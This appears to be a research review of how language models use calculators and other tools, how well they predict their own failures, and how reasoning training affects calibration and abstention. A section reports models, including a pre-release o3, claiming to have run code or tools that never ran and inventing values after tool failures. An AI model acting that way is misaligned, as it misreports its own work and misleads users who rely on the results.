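A model uses a tool by writing text. The program that runs the model, called a harness, describes the calculator in the prompt and explains how to request a calculation. When a user asks for 47 × 86, the model may write a request containing "47*86". The harness pauses the model, does the calculation, adds 4042 to the text and lets the model continue. The model can still fail by not writing the request, copying the numbers incorrectly or not using the result in its answer.

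### Results with and without a calculator

*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a calculator improves language models' answers. It ran each model once without the calculator, once with an instruction to use it, and once with the choice left to the model. The models were GPT-5.5 and six open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters.

One of their three arithmetic tests was GSM-Hard, 1,319 school-style word problems with large numbers in place of the usual small ones. Another was 1,000 multiplications of two to seven factors, each with up to four digits. The third was to square 1,000 numbers with 4 to 40 digits, 22 on average.

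On the products, the calculator corrected nearly every wrong answer from four of the open models (Gemma 3 27B, GPT-OSS 120B and two versions of Qwen3 30B) and almost never made a correct answer wrong. On the squares, those four got almost everything right with the calculator. Most of the open models got almost nothing right without it.

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, did not benefit. When it had to use the calculator on the products, it got 166 wrong that it had got right by itself, and it corrected none of its earlier errors. On the word problems, it lost 219 correct answers and gained 10. It failed all 1,000 squares with and without the calculator. Because the calculator's output is always correct, Wu and colleagues attribute these failures to the model's handling of the tool.

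Other models also had both gains and losses on the word problems, because a model has to work out which sum to do before a calculator can help. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested what happens when a tool receives the wrong input. He changed one detail, such as London to Manchester, in the first request that a model sent to a simulated weather, calendar, medical or shopping tool. The model received the result of the altered request and carried on. Over 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the tools returned no error message, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. In most of the runs that went from right to wrong, the model never repeated the request with the correct detail.

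If a model mistypes a digit when multiplying with a calculator, the calculator returns a wrong product without warning. The model could catch some of these mistakes by checking the product's last digit and approximate size, both of which models usually get right without a calculator.

Wu and colleagues also limited every reply to 512 tokens, which affects the scores without the calculator. Squaring a 22-digit number by long multiplication takes 484 single-digit products, so no model could have written out the working for most of these squares. The results show that the models need a calculator when they must answer briefly, but they might need it for fewer of the problems if they had room to work.

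### Ten attempts without the tool

In most earlier benchmarks of tool use, people or a strong model decided which questions require a tool. This works for the current weather, which no model can know from its training, but not for 867 × 671, which one model can solve reliably and another can't. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines tool necessity separately for each model. The model answers a question ten times without tools, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and a tool counts as necessary for that model on that question if at least one answer is wrong.

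This is a strict standard. If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, then

chance that the tool counts as unnecessary = p¹⁰

which is 90% for a p of 0.99, 60% for 0.95 and 11% for 0.8. A strict standard suits exact tasks, since a user who needs the right product has little use for a model that usually gets it. But the standard depends on the number of attempts. Averaged over the four models that Cheng and colleagues tested, the calculator was necessary on 26.2% of arithmetic items with five attempts, 32.0% with ten and 34.7% with fifteen.

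A quarter of their 4,000 arithmetic items are easy, such as 21 + 59 or the remainder of 562 divided by 8. Another 31% are short but use larger numbers, up to products of two three-digit numbers. The other 44% have several steps, and include chains of up to 39 single digits to add and subtract. After measuring necessity, the researchers gave each model a calculator and recorded whether the model used it. The table is calculated from their counts.

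| Model | Items where the calculator is necessary | Calls on those items | Calls on the other items | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 76% | 45% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 15% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 26% | 14% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% | 25% | 31% | 54.0% |

The mismatch is the share of all items on which a model called the calculator unnecessarily or failed to call it when needed. Qwen3-8B made unnecessary calls on 38.2% of items and missed necessary ones on 3.5%. Llama 3.2 3B more often missed necessary calls, doing so on 39.0% of items and making unnecessary calls on 15.0%. ChatGPT's voice mode made a similar omission when it kept counting the e's in "seventeen" without passing the question to a stronger model.

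Llama 3.2 3B also called the calculator less often on items where it needed help than on items where it didn't, so its calls were slightly worse than random as a guide to its limits. The other three models called it more often when they needed it, but their choices were still poor. Never using the calculator would have cut Qwen3-8B's mismatch from 41.7% to 14% and Qwen3-4B's from 26.5% to 21%. Llama 3.2 3B would have done better by always using it. Only Llama 3.1 8B did better than both always using it and never using it, by about two percentage points.

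The mismatch gives both errors the same weight, but an unnecessary call to a calculator wastes a little time, while a missed one may produce a wrong answer. On that view, Qwen3-8B behaves better, despite its high mismatch. A missed call does not always lead to an error, though, because the calculator also counts as necessary for items that a model gets right nine times out of ten.

The same model can overuse one tool and underuse another. Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a search tool and 817 factual questions, and the mismatch was between 30.8% and 41.8%. Qwen3-8B, which had overused the calculator, skipped more necessary searches than it made unnecessary ones.

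### Signs of need inside the model

A model that makes a poor decision about using a calculator may lack the information for a good one, or it may have the information and not use it. To find out which, Cheng and colleagues trained probes to predict from a model's internal vectors whether the calculator was necessary. They scored the probes on items not used in training, using the formula for the Delegate Game's introspection score, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

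For most of the models, the arithmetic probes scored above 0.4 across much of the middle and later layers. Applying the same formula to the reported counts gives the models' own calls a score of 0.22 for Qwen3-8B, 0.16 for Qwen3-4B, 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B and −0.07 for Llama 3.2 3B. The vectors therefore held better information about when a tool was needed than the models' decisions reflected.

The researchers also trained probes to predict whether the model was about to call the calculator, and these did well almost everywhere. Each probe is a list of weights that defines a direction in the space of the model's vectors. If **n** is the direction for need and **c** the direction for calling, their similarity is

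cos(**n**, **c**) = (**n** · **c**) / (|**n**| × |**c**|)

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the two Qwen models the directions were partly aligned in some middle layers on arithmetic. At the last token of the question, in the late layers that determine what the model writes next, the similarity fell close to zero in all the models. It was −0.018 in the final layer of Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model that the researchers added as a check. A vector that strongly indicates need there does little to make the model call the calculator.

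For each item, Cheng and colleagues then compared whether the calculator was necessary, what the probe predicted from the last layer, and what the model did. In most mismatches, the probe was right and the model acted against its prediction. This happened even on items where the probe was almost certain. They call this a knowing-doing gap.

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that shifted the models' vectors along the direction for calling a tool. This reversed at least 94.5% of the wrong decisions on arithmetic in the two models tested, so the direction does influence calls. The researchers did not test the direction for need in the same way, because a model's output does not directly show whether it registers a need.

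They used the probe for need to control the calculator, forcing the model to start a call when the probe predicted that the calculator was necessary and blocking calls otherwise. On held-out items, the mismatch fell from 41.58% to 9.42% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.83% to 14.75% for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of the improvement for Qwen3-8B did not require the probe, since never calling would have brought its mismatch down to about 14%. For Llama 3.1 8B, no fixed rule comes close to 14.75%.

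The probes may detect only that a sum looks long, which may not count as "knowing". Cheng and colleagues found weaker signals on the factual questions, probably, they suggest, because a question's wording is a poor guide to its difficulty. A formula based on the number of digits and the operation, like the one Lin and colleagues compared with GPT-3, might predict the need for a tool about as well. The probes also learned from thousands of labelled examples that the model never saw. The results show that the vectors contain enough information for a good decision, whether or not the model represents that information as a fact about itself.

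Wu and colleagues trained similar predictors. When one version of Qwen3 30B could choose whether to use a calculator, it did so for all 1,000 products and got essentially all of them right. When the predictor decided instead, the model used the calculator for 19% of the products and accuracy fell to 90%. If a calculator is free and never fails, it is better to use it every time. The predictor helped when the researchers limited calls to 20% of the products. Accuracy was 90% when the predictor chose which products got the calculator, compared with 82% when the model's requests were granted in order until the limit was reached. Judging when a tool is needed matters more for slow or expensive tools, such as web searches or calls to a stronger model.

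### Asking a model whether it needs help

In a simpler test, reported in an appendix, Cheng and colleagues told each model to decide first whether it needed an external tool, reply only yes or no, and then answer the question. The table compares these replies with the tool calls the same models made when they were not asked whether they needed one. Both score columns use the correlation formula from the probe tests, and the column for actual calls comes from the researchers' counts.

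| Model | Score of actual calls | Score of yes-or-no replies | Calls that contradicted the reply | Items where asking changed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 2.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 3.9% | 29.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.07 | 5.4% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.07 | 0.23 | 19.6% | 29.2% |

The replies were much worse than the probes at identifying when a tool was needed, but overall they were no worse than the models' ordinary decisions, since two models did better when asked and two did worse. Llama 3.2 3B improved from slightly below chance to slightly above it. On the factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B replied "no" every time.

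Once a model had answered whether it needed a tool, it usually acted accordingly. Cheng and colleagues expected this, because the answer becomes part of the text that the model continues. Asking first makes a model's answers and actions agree, but makes neither much more accurate. It also changes the decision on up to half of the items, so a benchmark that uses the question "do you need a tool?" may not measure how a model behaves when a user simply gives it a sum.

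Wu and colleagues asked each model whether it knew the answer or needed help, using three wordings that didn't mention any tool. For most of the open models, the predictor trained on internal vectors was better than these replies at identifying when the model needed help, and its advantage was largest for the smaller models.

GPT-5.5 is much newer and more capable than the models in the probe experiments. It rarely reported needing help on the GSM-Hard word problems, and it failed to call the calculator on many problems where doing so would have corrected its answer. On some of the word problems and many of the multiplication problems, it reported that it didn't need help but used the calculator anyway.

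A model that reports no need for a calculator and then calls one is not necessarily inconsistent, since an accountant who can add a column of figures by hand may still use a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 may also have judged its chances on the assumption that it could write out its working, in which case its replies could have been accurate for ordinary use but wrong under the 512-token limit. The missed calls are harder to excuse, because the model got those problems wrong when it had the tools to get them right. Even so, the replies and the calls show different degrees of caution, so a tester who collected only one of them would get a misleading picture of how well GPT-5.5 expects to do.

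### Why models use tools they don't need

Training is one possible explanation for unnecessary calls. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave models a Python interpreter and school-level word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They had each model try every question eight times without the tool, and classed a question as easy for that model if it succeeded at least half the time and hard otherwise. Then they let the model decide when to run code. The table shows accuracy and the average number of tool calls per question for five of the 16 models.

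| Model | Easy, no tool | Easy, tool available | Calls per easy question | Hard, no tool | Hard, tool available | Calls per hard question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% | 95.0% | 0.10 | 11.2% | 17.0% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% | 86.5% | 0.86 | 11.9% | 62.9% | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0% | 72.8% | 0.44 | 23.4% | 68.5% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3% | 94.2% | 0.98 | 9.0% | 20.1% | 1.26 |
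| Qwen3-8B | 99.2% | 97.6% | 0.56 | 8.1% | 10.3% | 0.92 |

Gemini 3 Pro used the tool almost as often on questions it could solve as on those it couldn't. The tool raised its accuracy on hard questions by 51 percentage points and lowered it on easy ones by more than 11. Zeng and colleagues think the calls add text that distracts the model without giving it useful information.

Part of the loss on easy questions may come from how they were sorted, because the same eight attempts appear to have been used both to sort the questions and to score the model without the tool. A model that solves a question half the time will sometimes solve it six times out of eight by luck, which puts the question in the easy group with a score of 75%. On new attempts it would do worse on average, with or without a tool. In the hard group, bad luck lowers the score without the tool, so the sorting inflates the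 gains there. This effect could explain a drop of a few points, but not the fall of Llama 3.2 3B from 88.6% to 39.4%, which matches its trouble with the calculator in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

Zeng and colleagues measured more finely what models can do alone by having them answer each question 1,024 times without tools, on a set that also included problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Tool use did not fall consistently as success without tools rose. Qwen3-8B made 2.2 calls per question on those it solved more than 90% of the time without tools. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no calls on questions they solved less than 20% of the time.

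The researchers give two causes. They argue first that models underestimate their own knowledge, and second that training rewards tool use. In the kind of reinforcement learning that teaches models to use tools, the model usually earns a reward for a correct final answer and pays nothing for the calls it made on the way. In the formula that Zeng and colleagues use, a call is worthwhile when

P(correct with the tool) − P(correct without it) > (λ / R) × extra cost of the call

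where R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight that training gives to cost. If λ is zero, any gain justifies a call, even one that raises the chance of success from 99.00% to 99.01%.

Their training runs fit this account. When Qwen2.5-7B was rewarded only for correct answers, its average number of tool calls on competition problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8 during training. The researchers then deducted 0.05 from the reward for each call in a correct solution. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a single call that always works gets a reward of 0.95. Answering without tools gets 2p − 1 on average, where p is the success rate, and this exceeds 0.95 when p is above 0.975. The deduction therefore favors dropping tool calls on questions the model nearly always solves without them.

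The new reward cut calls by 66.7% in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, while average accuracy changed by about one percentage point. The smaller model's calls fell from 2.2 to 0.3 per question on GSM8K and from 8.6 to 2.5 on the 2025 competition problems. It kept a larger share of its calls on the problems that were hardest for it, so it had become more selective. In another experiment, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model to prefer whichever of two solutions to the same question used fewer calls. Its calls fell by 82.8% and its accuracy rose by about three points.

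The claim that models underestimate their knowledge has less support. Zeng and colleagues inferred what the models expected from their tool calls, without asking them for estimates. A model can expect to succeed alone and still call the tool if there is no penalty for calling it. GPT-5.5's calls after it reported not needing the tool are also consistent with the reward explanation. But the lack of a penalty can't explain why Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 so often made no calls on questions they almost always failed. On those questions, the models probably overestimated their chances, or at least never detected a problem.

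### Reports of calculations that never happened

A model's answer can also refer to a tool that never ran, as in the WildChat conversations. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported the same behavior in a more capable model, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that it had tested before release (*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*). The model often claimed to have run Python code, although it had no code tool in those conversations. In one, it gave a large number as a random prime and said it had tested the number with a program. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying mistake. In another, it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro.

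Transluce suggested several possible causes. The model had probably trained with a code tool, so writing as if it had one may have become a habit that sometimes helped. OpenAI's system also discarded the model's hidden reasoning between turns. When a user asked how it had reached an answer, the model could no longer see that reasoning and could only give a plausible reconstruction, much like Claude's account of carrying the 1.

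Gurram measured how often models report results from tools they haven't used. He ran 13 models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, on tasks such as checking the weather or booking an appointment. A simple rule flagged a run when no tool had returned anything but the answer claimed a result from one. The share of flagged runs ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B. Two models acting as judges found more cases than the rule did, so these rates are lower bounds.

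Much of the problem came from the harness. Among the commercial models, 469 runs contained no executed tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same stretch of text. The harness did not stop the model after the request, and when it found a final answer, it ended the run without executing anything. The "result" in the answer was what the model predicted the tool would return.

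After a language model writes a request such as "get the weather in London", it tends to continue with a temperature, because that is what usually follows. A harness can prevent this by stopping the model at the request and inserting the real output. Qwen 2.5 14B used tools in 61% of runs under Gurram's harness and in 93.5% with its built-in format for tool calls. Gurram therefore describes the rates as properties of models in this harness, not of the models alone. They are a poor guide to how often people will see invented results in a well-built product. But the model still wrote the invented result as fact, and some models in the same harness almost never did.

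The invented results were hard to notice. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% on 306 runs when answers were graded by whether they contained words from a reference description, but 5.6% when a program also checked which tools had run and what they returned. Human annotators also missed some invented results. Three annotators marked 100 runs, and in eight of the disagreements with the checking program, the model had used no tool and described a plausible result. The annotators saw only the reference descriptions, which did not contain the correct values.

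Gurram also ran a small comparison with real tools, including a calculator and a Python interpreter. Four OpenAI models each did the same 80 tasks both ways, and they invented results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones. The difference is too small to suggest that the simulation caused the problem.

Models can also invent a value after a tool runs and fails. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions where it had to call a tool for a value such as an account balance, and the tool always returned something unusable. The main results cover 688 questions. Under a prompt like those companies use in products, 14.1% of replies either gave a value the tool had not supplied or refused for a made-up reason.

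The rate of misleading replies depended almost entirely on how the tool reported the failure. When the response was marked as an error, the model never misled the user. When it was marked "ok", 45.3% of replies were misleading if the value was blacked out and 23.3% if it was garbled. The model often missed failures that it had to recognise from the content. A calculator that returned an empty result marked "ok" would probably create the same risk.

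Sethi and colleagues reduced the rate from 14.1% to 0.87% by adding one sentence to the prompt, which required the model to write whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered. This worked far better than Cheng and colleagues' yes-or-no question about needing a calculator. The gap may arise because the model can see in the text whether a tool returned a usable value, but the text does not contain the past and future attempts that would show whether it can reliably multiply 867 by 671.

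## What reasoning training changes

A model without a calculator can do a long calculation by writing out the working, and reasoning models learn to do this unprompted. The model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes text that led to correct answers more likely. Models trained this way write more steps, try other approaches and recheck their results. This helps with some exact tasks, but it doesn't necessarily make a model better at judging whether it will get an answer right.

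### What written steps can fix

A reasoning model can split 867 × 671 into 867 × 600 = 520,200, 867 × 70 = 60,690 and 867 × 1 = 867, then add these to get 581,757. Each line needs only a short chain of steps, and the model can read earlier results from its own text. Spelling out "strawberry" before counting works the same way.

Long products stay difficult because every step has to be right. To multiply two 15-digit numbers correctly 90% of the time, a model can make only about one slip in 2,100 steps. If a model that slips once in a hundred steps checks its work and corrects nine slips out of ten, its chance of a correct product rises from 10% to 80%.

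Written steps also can't supply information that the model lacks. The model has to recall a word's letters from its weights before writing them down, and it may recall the wrong ones. A user on Google's developer forum reported in *How many rs in strawberrry* that none of four Gemini 2.0 models, including one thinking model, found the four r's in that misspelled word. One reply gave three, the count for the usual spelling. In Dai and Fan's tests, extra thinking also left the typical model's capacity to count long rows of identical items unchanged.

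Written reasoning can help models compare letter counts even when they don't have to spell a word. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) sent seven open models one letter per message, then asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The models had at least one forward pass per letter to update a running difference. But when they answered directly, they did about as well as chance, and their answers depended mostly on the last few letters. With thinking, they did better, and every letter had about the same influence on the answer.

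In the written reasoning, the models went back through the letters and recorded counts. Xue and colleagues infer that the models had no usable count until they wrote one. Their measurements do not rule out a hidden count that the models failed to use when answering directly, like those that Datta and colleagues found for letters in words. The number of reasoning tokens grew with the number of letters and depended much less on how close the two totals were.

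### SyntaxBench, with and without thinking

The October 2026 benchmark *SyntaxBench* tests six operations on character strings. Five use English words and random strings of matching length. In these, the model has to give a string's length, say whether it contains a certain letter, say whether it is a palindrome, pick the longest string in a list, or find the edit distance between two strings (the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other). In the sixth, the model gets a document of 200 to 500 words and two character positions, and has to return the exact text between them.

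The researchers tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Three of them ran in two modes, which makes 11 combinations of model and mode. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers when the prompt contained four solved examples.

| Model | Thinking | Length | Contains letter | Palindrome | Longest string | Edit distance | Text between positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
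| Qwen3.5 2B | Off | 70 | 83 | 83 | 48 | 26 | Incomplete |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Off | 88 | 96 | 94 | 82 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Off | 96 | 99 | 93 | 96 | 43 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Off | 98 | 98 | 95 | 98 | 33 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | On | 100 | 99 | 89 | 97 | 30 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Off | 96 | 99 | 93 | 99 | 38 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | On | 96 | 99 | 93 | 99 | 40 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | "Off" | 80 | 98 | 88 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
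| DeepSeek-R1 32B | On | 96 | 99 | 85 | 100 | 38 | 0.25 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | On | 97 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 89 | 6.75 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 31B | On | 97 | 100 | 88 | 69 | 34 | 0 |

Only the two Qwen3.6 rows give a clean comparison between thinking on and off. DeepSeek-R1 always reasons, and its "off" setting only stopped the benchmark from recording its reasoning. About 38% of the replies in that mode had no readable answer, so the model's large gains with thinking "on" are weak evidence that thinking helps. Gemma scored almost the same in both modes, which the researchers take as a sign that thinking made no difference. But the benchmark recorded zero thinking tokens with thinking on, so either the model did not think or the record is wrong.

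Thinking helped Qwen3.6 get every string's length right. On palindromes, thinking raised its accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt had no examples, but lowered it from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt had four. The drop occurred because the model recognised only 77% of the real palindromes, down from 91%. The researchers suggest that on tasks a model already does well, a chain of thought adds more noise than information. The examples may also have encouraged shorter reasoning, but the benchmark does not test this.

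On edit distance, thinking is not enough without a good procedure. GPT-OSS got 89% right, while the other four models with thinking on got between 30% and 40%. DeepSeek-R1 got 38% despite writing an average of 1,555 tokens per question.

None of the models could reliably find the text between two positions. GPT-OSS did best, at 6.75%. The English documents averaged 2,128 characters, so a model that numbered every character up to the right place would often need thousands of tokens. DeepSeek-R1 wrote only 381 on average, too few to do this for most documents, but it still answered, almost always wrongly. The researchers recommend using ordinary code for this task.

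They also warn against comparing English with random strings without accounting for tokens. Of 25 statistically reliable differences, 23 favoured the random strings, even though English words are more familiar. The average token held 3.2 characters of English but only 1.9 of random text, so the random strings exposed more of their letters. Researchers who ignore this could mistake an effect of the tokenizer for an effect of familiarity.

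Hidden letters can't be the whole explanation. Without thinking or examples, the models gave the right length for 43 of 44 single-token English words, even though they couldn't see any of the letters inside the token. For words of six or more tokens, accuracy was 46% without thinking and 75% with it. Those words are also longer and probably rarer, so a model has more letters to count and is less likely to have learned the length from text.

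### Better answers or better forecasts

Suppose a model gives itself a 95% chance of correctly multiplying any two four-digit numbers, but gets only 70% of the products right. If writing out the steps raises its success rate to 95%, the old forecast becomes accurate, although the model has learned nothing about itself. If the model learns to recheck its results, it may correct some and lose confidence in others, but only after it has started. A model with better self-prediction would give low odds, before starting, to the products it is going to get wrong, which it needs to do to decide whether to use a calculator.

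There is good evidence of higher success on many short exact tasks, including o4-mini's gains on SubTokenTest when it used more effort. The evidence on self-checking comes from other kinds of questions. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that when written reasoning contained a detected failure, self-correction was associated with a recovery rate 39 percentage points higher, though its effect across all questions was modest. On LogiQA2, a logical reasoning test, ordinary models did better than thinking models.

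Self-prediction is the hardest to measure. Barkan and colleagues turned reasoning off for their short coding tasks so that no model could solve a task before forecasting, but this may not remove all reasoning. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), the small model Qwen3-8B still wrote 4,062 tokens on average per competition problem with thinking off, compared with 11,394 with it on.

Barkan and colleagues left reasoning on for the longer software tasks and were surprised that reasoning models judged their chances of success no better than the other models. They also tested GPT-5.1 with reasoning off. Its estimates after finishing a task were significantly better than its first estimates at separating successes from failures when reasoning was off, but not when it was set to medium. This is the closest available test of whether reasoning improves forecasts, and it showed no benefit.

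### Confidence after a chain of thought

Results are better when a model states its confidence along with its answer. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models had better calibration and discrimination in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, a version of Qwen 2.5 that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 was about as accurate as the ordinary version (72.7% against 71.8%), but its expected calibration error was much lower (0.042 against 0.129).

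Higher accuracy cannot explain that improvement, because accuracy was nearly equal. Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to habits such as considering another answer and backtracking. Calibration improved steadily as the chain of thought went on, and it got worse when they removed those habits from the text. Much of the benefit comes from the reasoning process, since ordinary models also improved after seeing examples of such reasoning. Comparing Qwen3 with thinking on and off should have been the cleanest test, but the printed scores for its thinking mode match those of another model, QwQ, in every column, so one set was probably copied by mistake.

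*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true chances came from American life tables. The five reasoning models and six ordinary models guessed about equally well, but the calibration error was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the ordinary ones. The correlation between stated and true chances was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the ordinary ones.

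This test involves uncertainty about human lifespans, which a model can calculate from statistics. A model can do this well without knowing how often it miscounts letters. Across all 11 models, stated confidence also varied too little with difficulty. It averaged 34% when the true chance was about 10%, and 81% when the true chance was 92%.

More thinking can also make confidence estimates less accurate. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated how confident experts were in statements from climate reports. Its overconfidence grew from 6% to 21.3% as its reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens. The model was estimating other people's confidence, so the result bears only indirectly on self-assessment.

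### Reasoning on when a problem is out of reach

A model that cannot predict a failure might still detect it while working and stop. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and which gets harder with more numbers. Without special instructions, five open reasoning models almost never gave up, even at sizes where Qwen3-8B got more than 65% of the puzzles wrong. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 presented an expression worth 0.6 as equal to the target of 0.3.

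Telling the models that they could say they were unable to solve a puzzle helped some of them a little. GPT-OSS 120B still never refused. Under this instruction, Qwen3-32B attempted a puzzle that it usually fails in 20% of cases, and refused one that it usually solves in 3.4%. Among the hardest puzzles, it refused only about 30% of those beyond its ability. Its attempts at such puzzles used two to three times as many tokens as its refusals.

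Guan and colleagues blame a training reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which makes a refusal worth no more than a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues make the same argument about benchmarks. Guan and colleagues instead gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then earns

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average by answering, which is better than refusing only if p is above one half. They also rewrote failed attempts as refusals and added them to the training data. Futile reasoning fell from 65.5% to 7.0% in Qwen3-8B and from 78.6% to 1.0% in Qwen3-14B, and accuracy held up.

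This shows that a model can learn to stop, but not that it can predict failure. Anyone can check a Countdown answer by working out the expression, so a model can refuse because its search found nothing. A model that multiplies two ten-digit numbers incorrectly gets no similar sign of its error. The models also refused after reasoning, and a user deciding whether to use a calculator needs the warning earlier.

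Sometimes a model continues despite internal signs of a problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found this with unanswerable questions: the models' internal vectors showed a tendency to abstain, but it was usually too weak to interrupt the reasoning. This resembles the gap Cheng and colleagues found between needing a calculator and calling one. In *Stop Before You Fail* (2025), reasoning models never abstained on mathematics questions they could not solve until the researchers used signals in the models' hidden states or written reasoning to make them stop.

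Reasoning training may even make models less likely to decline questions. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found the reasoning versions worse at declining questions they should not answer. Their chains of thought contained more expressions of doubt, but their final answers were still definite. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar pattern across six model families. These questions lack necessary information, whereas "How many r's are in 'strawberry'?" is complete, so the results may not apply to exact tasks.

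### Choosing to answer without thinking

Some products now let the model decide how much to reason. According to Anthropic's *Working with Claude Opus 4.7*, Claude decides how much to think about each question and answers simple ones immediately. Developers can limit this choice with an effort setting. According to *Adaptive thinking*, Amazon's cloud documentation for Claude, the model always thinks at high effort, the default, may skip thinking for very simple queries at medium effort, and skips it for simple tasks at low effort. A model that answers immediately has in effect judged that its direct answer will be good enough.

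Researchers have studied the choice of whether to think before answering mainly on mathematics. In *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026), a specially trained model skipped thinking on up to 77.6% of the relatively easy problems in MATH-500 and thought more often about harder ones. It was more accurate on the problems where it skipped thinking, as expected if those were the easy ones. It also did better at every level of difficulty than the original model did when it always thought or never thought, which is better evidence that it chose well.

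Without such training, it is harder to choose between answering directly and reasoning at length. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) compares methods for making this choice before a model has written anything. Methods that used the model's internal state did best, and they clearly beat random choice in the smallest of the three models, which has 1.5 billion parameters. *HRBench* (2026) includes a system prompt that instructs the model to assess a problem's difficulty, answer simple problems directly and reason at length about complex ones.

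There appears to be no study that scores the choice of whether to think on letter counts, spelling and long products. As with forecasts, the choice should be easier for products than for letters. A rule based on apparent difficulty would send most letter questions to the faster, less reliable mode. Skipping thinking is not always a mistake, though, since Qwen3.6 judged palindromes better without it when it had examples.

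Companies make the same choice for whole products. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed the change in April, calling it "the wrong tradeoff", after users said they would rather start with high effort and lower it for simple tasks.

To test whether direct answers improve with feedback within a conversation, Xue and colleagues had models play ten letter-counting games in a row without thinking and told them after each game whether they were right. The answers got worse over the ten games and depended even more on the latest letters. The models also put more of their probability on a single reply, so by that measure they became more confident. Xue and colleagues did not ask for forecasts, and the models had no option to switch thinking on.
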